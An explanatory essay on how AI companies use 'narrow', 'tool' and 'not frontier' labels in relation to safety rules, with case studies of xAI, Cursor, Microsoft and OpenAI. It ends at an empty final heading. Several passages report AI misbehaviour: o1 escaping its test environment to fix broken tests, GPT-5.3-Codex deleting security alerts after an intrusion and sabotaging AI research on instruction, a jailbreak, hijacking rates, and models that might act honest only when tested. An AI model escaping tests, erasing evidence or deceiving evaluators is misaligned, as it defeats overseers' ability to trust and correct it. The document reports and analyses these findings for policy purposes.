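# How AI developers use "narrow" and "tool" labels to place their products outside safety scrutiny

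## What the labels mean and why safety rules depend on them

Safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) rarely cover all AI. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, puts its heaviest duties on systems for sensitive uses such as hiring and on the most capable general-purpose models. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, applies only to developers whose models took an enormous amount of computation to train. Products outside these categories face lighter duties or none, so how a company describes a product can have legal consequences. Companies describe a product as a tool or an assistant, or state that it is not high-risk or not a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). They seldom use the term "narrow AI".

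*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17 percent to development costs. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue. A firm facing these costs and fines has a financial reason to obey the letter of the law and to look for the least regulated category it allows.

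### The basic terms

A narrow AI system, such as a chess program, is one that can competently do only one task or a small set of related tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) instead defines a narrow system as one designed to do a single task or a few very similar ones. The difference matters because a product designed for one task may be able to do many others.

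The opposite of narrow is general-purpose, which the AI Act defines separately for models and for products. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different downstream products. GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, is an example. A general-purpose AI system is a product that is built on such a model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. ChatGPT is a familiar example, since it can both draft a letter and debug a program.

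A product's intended purpose is the use its maker specifies for it, including the context and conditions of use. The maker specifies this in the instructions, technical documents, and promotional or sales materials and statements. If a company sells software "for sorting job applications", that is its intended purpose, whatever else a customer might do with it. The company therefore writes most of the evidence about its own product's purpose, though its advertisements count as well as its manuals.

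The Act also divides responsibility mainly between providers, which carry most of the duties, and deployers. A provider develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its own work. The firm that makes the application-sorting software is the provider, and a supermarket that uses it to hire cashiers is the deployer.

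None of these terms measures danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, covers general-purpose AI and leaves out "narrow systems such as self-driving cars", which can kill people. It is also not always clear whether a product is narrow or general-purpose. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt such models to many tasks within biology. Someone who thinks of biology as one domain could just as easily call it narrow.

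### The model and the product built on it

Suppose a furniture shop puts a help bot on its website that answers questions about deliveries and returns and declines everything else. The bot's purpose is narrow, but it very likely runs on a general-purpose language model that another company trained and that can also write essays or computer code.

For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no consistent boundary between a model and the product, or system, built on it. For today's neural networks, they propose defining the model as the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that arranges them. They define the system as one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects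 the parts.

On that definition, the furniture shop's restrictions belong to the system. A bot of this kind usually works from a system prompt, a standing written instruction such as "answer only questions about orders". The prompt steers the model's answers but doesn't change its parameters, so the model stays as general as before. A developer can also fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of the desired task, which does change the parameters. Even so, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) classes a fine-tuned general-purpose model as general-purpose, because it still relies on the broad internal representation it learned in its original training.

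The bot may involve three companies. The company that trained the model is the model's provider, the software firm that built the bot on top of it is what the Act calls a downstream provider, and the shop is the deployer. But if the shop commissioned the bot and runs it under its own name, the shop may itself be a provider. The label "only a help bot" may accurately describe the shop's product, but it doesn't settle what should be required of the company that trained the model.

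Sun and colleagues discuss cases in which courts and regulators have already had to distinguish between a model and the product built on it. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them rather than with the underlying model because components they had added led the model to produce the material. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used in its training, then let it return after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. The disclosures changed the product, but the personal data may have remained in the model.

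The third case, Clearview AI, is the most relevant here because the company itself relied on the boundary. Regulators objected on privacy grounds to its face-recognition system, which drew on up to three billion images. Clearview replied that its algorithm and its database of facial data were separate components, so the algorithm was merely a neutral back end. The company kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute that difference mainly to privacy law, so the case is only weak evidence that Clearview's argument worked.

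### Catastrophic risk and particular uses

Two quite different worries lie behind AI safety rules, and a label that answers one of them may have no bearing on the other.

Scrutiny of catastrophic risk concerns mass casualties or harm on a comparable scale, which could come from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that its operators can no longer correct or shut down. The risk depends on what the model can do, and regulators would like to know that before anyone uses it. Wang and colleagues are generally sceptical of rules that single out models by technical properties such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. They accept such rules as a last resort, where rules about uses would be impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harms. Catastrophic or irreversible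 damage is the obvious case for such rules, since a remedy after the event may come too late.

Scrutiny of particular uses focuses on the people affected by a decision or a service, such as a job applicant whom software wrongly rejects or a patient who gets bad advice. Wang and colleagues recount that for years before ChatGPT, regulators applied existing sectoral law to AI in employment, credit, housing and public benefits. Those rules assumed that a system was built for one known task and that an auditor could test it against known right answers.

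The AI Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as Tristan Marcelin summarises it in the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues use the same term for the effects of widespread AI use on society, such as disruption to the labour market.

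Much of the surviving record of how companies label their products concerns particular uses, as one would expect given where governments have legislated. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that prohibitions address what people do with a system nearly four times more often than what it can do. Because of this imbalance, if a vendor keeps its recruitment software out of a hiring law, we can infer little about whether similar wording would keep a powerful model out of a law on catastrophic risk.

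### Four claims that can take a product out of scope

The labels vary, but most of them amount to one of four claims:

1. The product does only one small task.
2. The product merely assists a human, who makes the decision.
3. The product is a general tool with no purpose of its own, so responsibility lies with the deployer.
4. The product is not at the frontier.

Yew and colleagues describe a tactic corresponding to each. They study "avoision", conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, and include a tactic only if it complies with the letter of the AI Act, runs against the Act's intent and saves the firm something. They acknowledge that little such conduct had been documented under the Act when they wrote, and they rely heavily on analogies from other fields of law, so their work describes firms' incentives rather than what firms have done.

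The claim that a product does only one small task is sometimes correct. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* reports, exclude models limited to narrow tasks such as transcribing speech or sharpening images. Those models can do only narrow tasks, unlike the model behind the furniture shop's bot. Yew and colleagues describe a subtler use of the claim. Under the Act, someone who changes a system's intended purpose can take over the provider's duties, so the original provider has an incentive to overlook other ways customers might use the system and to define its purpose as narrowly as possible.

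Yew and colleagues imagine a firm adding a human "veneer" so that it can claim its AI merely assists a person. The AI offers advice that the person is free to ignore, and the firm argues that the product has no real autonomy and so is not an AI system at all. This argument looks weak because the Act's definition of an AI system allows for "varying levels of autonomy" and lists recommendations among the outputs it covers. The claim that the AI merely assists may be stronger on the separate question of whether a system counts as high-risk. On both questions, the practical objection is that people tend to over-rely on automated advice. When they do, adding a human changes the product's legal description more than its effects.

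Dessislava Savova, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, defends the general-tool claim in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*. She argues that providers of general-purpose systems could definitively say they did not design them for a particular high-risk use. On this reading, failing to prevent a use is different from intending it, and most of the responsibility should move to the deployer. The argument fails if the provider's own documentation mentions high-risk uses. In an example from Yew and colleagues, a firm could present a product for schools as a general-purpose model that happens to have educational uses, and reach the same classrooms with fewer duties.

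Schwab and colleagues point out that generality describes the range of tasks a model performs, while "frontier" describes its capability relative to the best models of the day, so a fully general model can still fall below the frontier. If a law defines the frontier by training compute, Yew and colleagues expect some developers to stay under the threshold by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model may perform nearly as well. If the law uses capability tests instead, a developer could choose tests on which its model does poorly.

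A company making the narrow claim says that its product has one modest purpose, while a company making the general-tool claim says that its product has no particular purpose. Both claims can't be true of the same thing, but they can be true of different layers, such as the shop's bot and the model beneath it. Either claim can still draw attention to safety rules. Sorting job applications is a narrow task, but stating it as the intended purpose points directly to the rules on hiring. Calling the same software a general tool draws attention away from those rules and towards the ones for general-purpose models. Yew and colleagues regard the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems as much heavier than those for even the riskiest general-purpose models. If they are right, the "general" label would bring lighter requirements for many products in sensitive fields.

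### How loosely governments define generality

This matters more because governments do not agree on what "general-purpose" means. Schwab and colleagues examined the European Union and nineteen countries that host no frontier developer, which excludes the United States and China, with a cut-off of 30 July 2026. They found 52 definitions of general-purpose AI, or of a related class such as generative AI, across seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions. Of the 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals in their sample, 59 contained provisions bearing on general-purpose AI without defining it.

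More than two thirds of the 52 definitions do not mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks. Eighteen define generative AI by the kind of content it produces, and so contain none of the six features the researchers looked for, which include scale, breadth of tasks and use as a foundation for other systems. Only four describe a system in the AI Act's sense, and only the EU separates models from systems in binding law. In fifteen of the seventeen jurisdictions, coverage depends on whether a product matches a written description. The EU and South Korea add a capability threshold and let authorities designate a model as covered.

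Precise definitions are also least common in binding instruments, where they would matter most. Of the twenty binding instruments in the sample, five define the class.

The 58 percent figure needs some care because Schwab and colleagues included laws written in technology-neutral language if they targeted a harm such as AI voice cloning and expressly covered AI-generated material. Some of the 59 may therefore never have been intended to govern a class of models. Many of these provisions also bind those whom an older regime already governed, such as platforms or supervised firms, so even without a definition, these companies gain nothing by calling their products narrow. The label is most useful to a company when a rule depends on generality but describes it only in words, because the company can argue that its product does not fit the description.

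## The case for judging AI by its intended use, and the case against

A government can avoid having to define "general" AI by regulating what people do with AI. Under a use-based rule, a bank that scores borrowers with software has certain duties whatever kind of software it uses. A capability-based rule attaches duties to a model based on what it can do, or on a proxy such as training compute, before anyone has chosen a use for it. The AI Act contains both kinds of rule. Companies have pressed European lawmakers to rely more on use-based rules, but that approach also has independent defenders.

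### The argument for regulating uses

IBM argued for judging AI by its intended use well before ChatGPT appeared, in *IBM calls for precision regulation on AI* (Hagemann and Leclerc, 2020), written for the company's policy lab. Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, gave the best-known version of the argument to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. "AI is just a tool", she said in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023). She compared it to a wrench, which people use to assemble a desk or an airplane, and argued that the rules for desks and airplanes depend far more on their use than on the wrench. By the same reasoning, she said, a chatbot that recommends restaurants should face lighter rules than a system that supports decisions on credit, housing or employment. She asked Congress to define the high-risk uses and require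 impact assessments for them, and said that regulating generative AI apart from its applications would be "a serious error".

Montgomery also argued in The Hill that the Federal Railroad Administration knows the railroads, whereas a new agency for AI would start with no such knowledge. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, made a similar point about finance in Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, saying that banking regulators never treated AI as a different technology and "were always going to regulate the use case".

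IBM still wanted developers to bear some responsibility. Montgomery wanted them to disclose technical information about a model's development, performance and training data, and IBM's *From Principles to Practice* calls for both creators and deployers to be accountable. But she assigned the continual monitoring and retesting of high-risk systems to the organisations that deploy them, in IBM's case often its customers. The wrench analogy also fits poorly with IBM's decision to drop its general-purpose facial recognition products, which was at least partly a judgement about the tool. Montgomery testified that the company made that decision after considering "the risk posed by the technology" as well as the public debate about its use.

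The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They use the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a project deadline, and the attacker never has to show the model the harmful web page or attachment. To reliably refuse phishing emails, the model would have to refuse to write any emails, including marketing. They argue that biological weapons raise the same difficulty, because most of an attacker's questions would be about ordinary laboratory work. They would put the main defences where the attacks arrive, for example in email scanners.

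Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material, which they say a model should refuse to produce. They also say their argument applies mostly to misuse and less strongly to accidents and bias. The phishing example is therefore of little help in judging recruitment software that wrongly rejects people when an employer uses it as its maker intended.

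*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. It supports regulators' focus on how AI is used rather than how it is developed, with exceptions such as transparency requirements. The paper argues that the developer of a general model cannot know every setting in which others will deploy it, and so cannot manage the risks of each one. But it doesn't support every use-based law. It says that classing hiring or insurance as "high-risk" may be a mistake, because the tasks within each field range from automated decisions about people to reading scanned text.

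The law already tends toward this approach in some areas. Wang and colleagues point out that courts do not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people organise by phone, since liability usually requires foreseeable harm. They also warn that rules about a particular technique encourage workarounds. When the European Union regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops were not covered by those rules and may be no safer. A rule about effects on health and the environment would have been harder to avoid.

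The case for judging AI by its intended use is easiest to make for a truly narrow system such as a chess engine. Testing whether one could help someone make a pathogen would be pointless. Even *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), which calls for hard limits on the most powerful systems, proposes proportionate oversight for specialised ones. But a chess engine is harmless because of what it can't do, and it would still only play chess if its maker advertised it as a medical adviser. Judging it by intended use gives the right answer because that use happens to match its capabilities.

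### What a general model brings to every product

A product that runs on a general model can do more than its intended purpose requires. Relins and Birks (2026) make this argument about British policing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. They write that a general model's open-ended output, learned biases and fluent but unreliable explanations "travel with the model into every system built upon it", so governance documents should classify a product by "the model, not the wrapper". If a general model performs even one step, such as extracting details from a report for a conventional risk score, they would treat the whole system as general-purpose. This demanding standard makes more sense for a police force than for the furniture shop's help bot, which it would also cover.

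The wrench comparison also fails because a mechanic can inspect a wrench, while a police force that uses a proprietary model over the internet cannot see the model's internals. The police can test the model on their own cases and perhaps fine-tune it, but they can't examine or redo the original training. Wang and colleagues prefer use-based rules but still refuse to exempt developers, who keep access to the core components and control what they release. The railroad regulator, too, may know very little about how a language model will behave in a dispatch office, despite knowing railroads well.

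Existing law does not neatly divide the blame either. Wang and colleagues explain that under the American "component parts doctrine", the supplier of a part is liable if the part is defective, if integration makes it defective, or if the supplier takes a substantial role in the integration. Courts applying this doctrine need to distinguish the part from the finished product. Once another company has fine-tuned a model and built it into an application, this may require a long and expensive inquiry into who changed what.

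A product's use can also be harder to classify than Montgomery's examples suggest. Relins and Birks observe that an AI summary of an incident report looks like clerical help until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. They worry that a "low-stakes" category will let harmful tasks through. Narayanan and Kapoor have the opposite worry, that lists of sensitive fields will catch harmless tasks. A vendor's statement that its software "summarises documents" would not solve either problem.

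Rules about listed uses are weakest against catastrophic misuse, because someone who wants to build a biological weapon will not register that use or respect the purpose in the manual. Narayanan and Kapoor are more reluctant than Wang and colleagues to make an exception for such misuse. The writer Derek Thompson argues that AI is abnormal because dangerous abilities can emerge without its developers knowing. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that restricting releases gains a few months at most, since models that anyone can download soon catch up. They would rather focus on defences such as hospital computer security and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

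This is a serious argument about which defence works, but it doesn't show that a powerful model is harmless in a modest product. If anything, its premise is that dangerous abilities will spread. Narayanan and Kapoor also list transparency and auditing as requirements that they and their opponents agree on. Disagreement over whether AI is "just a tool" can matter less to policy than one might expect. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 forum reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls their view of AI deeply wrong but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct.

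### "Tool AI" as a design

"Tool" had a more exact meaning in an older debate about advanced AI. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that meaning in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a research group that worried about superintelligent agents. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, quotes his definitions at length but rejects his conclusion.

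Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating, from some data, which action would maximise a chosen quantity. A tool then shows the user the calculation, including the likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool in this sense. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can change the settings or ignore the suggestion. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to deceive anyone. Because programmers can usually separate calculating the best action from carrying it out, he thought tools should be "our default picture" even of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

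A tool of this kind doesn't have to be narrow, since it could give expert advice on everything as long as a human decided what to do with the advice. Montgomery's wrench is a tool in another sense, because it has no purpose until someone picks it up. A company that calls its chatbot "just a tool" could mean either, and the case for lighter scrutiny depends on which one it means.

Karnofsky's proposal met objections at once. According to *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, replied that building a tool AI would be difficult and that people would not obviously develop AGI that way. A systems administrator commenting on Karnofsky's post described writing programs to answer questions in ordinary office computing and, once they answered reliably, letting them act with as little human input as possible.

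Gwern turned that habit into an economic argument. If human checks take up half the time of each trading decision, no improvement to the algorithm can make the whole process more than twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, if the human accounts for a fraction *h* of the original time, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/*h*. As the software improves, the human accounts for more of the remaining delay, so the gain from removing the human grows. The human may also stop adding much. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, humans went from choosing most of the moves to picking among the program's suggestions, and later mainly to preparing openings.

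Gwern adds that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster. A program that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and when to consult an outside source. Because it can also decline to act, it should do at least as well as a program that never acts, given enough experience to learn when acting helps. This argument addresses performance but not whether the agent is equally safe. Gwern concedes that legal rules and fear of disasters could slow or even stop the shift to agents, though he expects the pressure to remain.

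Events have supported Gwern's commercial argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies are deliberately making their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. It also cites OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. A company may accurately describe its product at launch as one that only gives advice, but have good commercial reasons to make it more agentic within a year.

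In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that general ability doesn't have to come from a single agent. He proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform tasks for people, including developing new services. Together they could do nearly anything, and agents would be just one class of product among them. Drexler also disagrees with Gwern about incentives, at least for the largest decisions, arguing that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic choices to AI.

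Drexler's most useful claim for assessing narrow labels is that a system can have broad knowledge of the world and still perform a bounded task. Such knowledge can improve a translation service, for instance, without giving it any other job. If he is right, a narrow product built on a general model need not be a contradiction. But the task stays bounded because of how developers build the service and what information and resources they let it use, not because of how they describe it. Nor does Drexler regard services as safe by definition. He expects that they could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build.

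Aguirre's later defence of tools is stricter still. He sees the greatest danger in systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. What he calls "Tool AI" may be very capable but does not combine all three, and the more capable it is, the more controllable engineers must make it. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre and others, has also publicly argued for controllable tools over AGI. Aguirre would impose strict liability on developers of systems with all three properties and give developers of more limited systems a safe harbour from it. Companies would then gain as much from calling their products tools as from building tools, so someone would have to measure autonomy, generality and intelligence.

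### What building a narrow system required

Relins and Birks focus on how a product is made rather than on the finished product. A developer who wants to predict which offenders will offend again has to define reoffending, collect past cases with known outcomes and measure how often the predictions are wrong. With those figures, anyone can compare error rates between ethnic groups or ages. A tester can also vary the inputs to find out which ones most affect the score. Even a developer who doesn't care about safety has to do most of this to make the system work. Outsiders can then, at least in principle, inspect the task definition, the data and the error rate.

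Building such systems also took money, data and specialists. Relins and Birks think this kept the number of systems low enough for regulators and auditors to have a realistic chance of keeping up.

With a general-purpose model, a police force can have witness statements summarised by writing a prompt. It does not need to define a good summary, label examples or calculate an error rate. An auditor may later find that nobody defined the limits of the task. Some faults would not show up in an error rate anyway, such as a tendency to call one ethnic group "aggressive" where the model would call another "distressed".

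Relins and Birks consider human review a poor safeguard for general-purpose AI. An officer can weigh a risk score against other facts about a case, but finding what a fluent summary has left out means reading the statements, which is the work the software was supposed to save. They want police guidance to separate narrow from general-purpose AI and to prefer a narrow tool where one is feasible. They would pause operational use of general-purpose models in policing until researchers have methods and findings for the particular tasks.

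Their argument has limits. Relins and Birks themselves acknowledge that some narrow systems in criminal justice have a poor record. *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from the company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. Having a defined task and a measured error rate didn't prevent that mistake, but it did give outsiders something definite to check.

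A general model also doesn't always make measurement impossible. A police force that uses one to sort reports into five categories could label a sample by hand and calculate error rates much as before. The argument is strongest when it concerns open-ended writing, and when it is about what developers have to do rather than what they could do. A narrow-sounding purpose used to be fair evidence that someone had specified and measured the task, but it no longer is for a product built on a general model.

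### Three premises that evidence can test

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that context matters, and nothing in the opposing case refutes them. But a regulator who relies on a company's account of that context needs three further things to be true:

1. The stated purpose limits what the product does. If a customer can talk the furniture shop's bot into writing malicious code, "answers questions about orders" describes the shop's hopes for it. Experimenters can restrict a general model with a prompt or fine-tuning and then ask it for things outside its purpose. Failures matter most for catastrophic risk, where a single success by an attacker could be enough.

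2. Someone checks the classification. Companies often decide for themselves whether a rule applies, a practice known as self-classification. A use-based law works only if a regulator, auditor or court can learn of that decision and overturn it. Enforcement records and audits can show how often anyone does. For hiring or medical software, an unchecked label could keep the people affected from ever getting the protection that the law promises them.

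3. Products stay within their purpose. An accurate label can go out of date when a provider adds features, substitutes a stronger model or lets an adviser start to act, as Gwern would predict. Customers can also find uses that the provider never listed. Comparing a product's original documents with its later versions, and with records of how people use it, would show how far it has moved and whether the provider revised the classification.

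## What companies say in public about their own products

Developers have usually described an AI product in a launch post, a technical report or a remark to a journalist before a regulator looks at it. Developers of large models also commonly publish a system card, or model card, which reports how they tested a model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. In the United States, this was voluntary in early 2025. Each developer decided which products its safety policy covered, so a label could exempt a product from scrutiny without any statute being involved. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to follow the safety policies they publish, so the wording of those policies now matters legally as well.

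A public statement shows how a company presented a product on a particular date, but not why it chose those words, since it could have used the same wording for commercial, technical or legal reasons. A company may also have run safety tests without publishing a report.

### Systems for a single field

Of the companies discussed here, Microsoft came closest to calling its own work "narrow AI". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a new team in November 2025 to build what he called humanist superintelligence. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and praises a medical program as a "narrower form of domain specific superintelligence". Suleyman argued that a series of such focused systems "poses less severe alignment or containment challenges". He used "alignment" to mean making an AI care enough about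 people not to harm them, and "containment" to mean securing and controlling it. He went further in a news report carried by LexisNexis, saying that specialist models could be superhuman at their jobs while posing "virtually no existential risk whatsoever".

Suleyman wrote that nobody he had met could say how to contain a system that keeps improving itself forever. By his reasoning, a system with a bounded job and little autonomy avoids some of that problem, much as Aguirre argued about Tool AI.

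Suleyman's evidence was that Microsoft's medical program, MAI-DxO, solved 85 percent of a set of very hard diagnostic puzzles from the New England Journal of Medicine, on which he put the best human doctors at about 20 percent. This measures diagnosis, and the essay reports no test of whether the program is easier to control or what it can do outside medicine. He also calls MAI-DxO an "orchestrator", which usually means software that directs other models, so the product may be narrow but not the models it directs. In the news report, one of his examples of specialist AI was a system that develops molecules. Designing molecules is a single field, but it is also one of the abilities that worry people who study chemical and biological weapons.

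Suleyman's wider plan was less narrow than these phrases suggest. His first example of an application was a companion for everyone that would help people learn, work and feel supported, which is hard to describe as one domain. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported that he planned to build safer, more human-centred "frontier models". He did not ask for lighter rules, and wrote that accountability and oversight "are to be welcomed", so his statement did not take any product out of any identifiable review. If it had an effect, it changed which risks readers would think worth checking in a medical or scientific system.

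### Coding models

Cursor, which makes a programming environment in which AI writes and edits code, trains some of its own models. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes Composer 2 both as a "specialized model" for software engineering and as "a frontier-level coding model". Both descriptions can be true, since a model can be among the best at one thing. But if a safety rule applied only to "frontier" models, the first description would suggest that Composer 2 was exempt and the second that it was covered.

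Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, made the strongest claim that a product is narrow. According to The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2*, he told Bloomberg that the company had trained Composer 2 only on code. "It won't help you do your taxes," he said, and it couldn't write poems either. He was explaining how a small, cheap model could compete with large ones.

Cursor's own technical account is more qualified. According to the web summary of the Composer 2 technical report, Cursor deepened an existing base model's coding knowledge by training it further on a data mix that "emphasizes code". VentureBeat's *Cursor's new coding model Composer 2 is here* reported that the base was Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that anyone can download. Sanger may have been speaking only of Cursor's own training, but a customer who heard "only code" would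 be misled about the model's origin. By Wang and colleagues' test, that origin makes Composer 2 general-purpose. The extra training may well have made it worse at poetry, but someone would have to test that.

Cursor published many measurements of its models' coding ability. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on the company's own benchmark, which it built from real problems in large codebases, and Cursor also reported results on public coding tests. Safety documents are harder to find. *Model Drop*, a newsletter on new models, noted that the next version, Composer 2.5, launched in May 2026 without a system card. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that this version also runs on Kimi K2.5 and rivals leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic at software engineering. Sanger's remark was about price, and he didn't claim that a specialised model needs no safety report, so it shouldn't be read as the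 reason for the missing card.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did make an argument of that kind. On 20 August 2025 xAI (2025) published its *Risk Management Framework*, which set a condition for deploying any model. The model had to have a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a test of whether a model lies under pressure. MASK asks a question neutrally and then asks it again in a setting that encourages a false answer. In one item the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes, having said no when asked neutrally, the test counts a lie.

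Six days later, xAI released a coding model with a score of 71.9 percent. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports the score, but xAI wrote that the result did not "currently pose serious concerns" because it had made the model for coding and did not expect wide use as a general assistant. Yet xAI had treated the model as general when deciding what to test. Earlier in the same card, it explained that it had repeated most of the tests from Grok 4, its larger general model, because the coding model "can be used as a general-purpose chat model".

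The stated purpose may also have affected which tests xAI ran, though the company did not say so. It left out tests for political bias, persuasion and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with the user). Its framework lists sycophancy among the traits that may raise the risk of losing control of a model.

The rest of the card is fairly informative. The model refused all the harmful requests in xAI's own set, even when testers tried to trick it, but attackers hijacked it in 26.9 percent of trials on another benchmark. xAI argued that the model posed a low risk because it was weaker than Grok 4 on every measure of dangerous knowledge the company used. But the model still outscored human experts on questions about practical virology, scoring 28.7 percent to their 22.1. It did worse than experts at finding mistakes in biological protocols, with 19.9 percent to their 38.4.

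*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post by the watchdog AI Lab Watch, pointed out that the framework's threshold had no exception for a model's use or abilities. The Information then reported that xAI had broken its own policy, and quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, saying that the company was "trying to do so quietly". This is a guess about motive, and not obviously a good one, since xAI printed the score in a table. But the company did not acknowledge that the score exceeded its limit.

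It is unclear how much the breach matters for safety. The same AI Lab Watch post argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk, because a model with hidden goals could behave honestly whenever it suspects a test. xAI also ran MASK as ordinary chat, without the software that lets the model edit files and run programs, so the score provides little direct evidence about honesty during coding. Still, a programmer needs to know whether an agent is telling the truth when it reports that its tests passed, and the coding label gives no reason to expect that it is. xAI could have responded better by testing for dishonesty during coding work.

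Microsoft's *Grok Code Fast 1*, a page in its catalogue of models for business customers, says the model puts speed and cost ahead of broad reasoning. But the same page explains xAI's safety work by saying that xAI's models "push the frontier of AI capabilities".

### A specialised model with a full safety report

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) contains an argument similar to xAI's, but the company took a different approach to testing. It wrote that tests of harmful conversation did not reflect the real risks of a "coding-focused model" that it had not designed for conversation. It published the results of those tests anyway, and it did not use the model's purpose as a reason to skip the tests for catastrophic risk.

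OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, requires extra safeguards for models at its "High" level. The company applied that level to GPT-5.3-Codex in biology and chemistry, as it had for other recent models, and for the first time in cybersecurity. It had no definitive proof that the model could carry out serious cyberattacks, but decided that it could not rule this out because the model had crossed the warning thresholds on all three cyber tests. In one test, which involved breaking into simulated networks, the model succeeded in 80 percent of scenarios, compared with about 53 percent for the previous coding model. During one exercise, it found a key in a log file, used it to reach the security system and deleted the alerts that its intrusion had set off.

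Outside groups also tested the model, including the security firm Irregular, the safety group Apollo Research, and government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom. OpenAI published some unflattering results from this work. The British institute needed about ten hours of manual work to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. Apollo found that the model, when told to sabotage AI research, did so better than earlier models or human practitioners.

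This case weakens any general claim that companies use specialised labels to avoid testing. It also shows why the label is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. A model that is very good at finding and fixing software faults is likely to be good at exploiting them. That specialised skill was the main source of the danger in this case, and testing only the model's conversation would have missed it.

OpenAI was meanwhile selling GPT-5.3-Codex as more than a code writer. The system card says it has the "professional knowledge capabilities" of the general model GPT-5.2 and compares working with it to working with a colleague. Ars Technica covered the model under the headline *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026), and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.3-Codex* listed designers, product managers and data scientists among the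 intended users. When SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, Cursor (2026) likewise wrote that it had gone from completing lines of code to "building AI teammates".

This language fits poorly with the claim that a product merely assists a human who makes the decisions. Suleyman stays close to that claim, promising a "subordinate, controllable AI" that supports human roles, but the coding companies advertise how much work a customer can hand over. A firm that later told a regulator its agent was only an assistant would have to explain why it described the agent differently in its launch posts.

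### Business customers as a reason for lower risk

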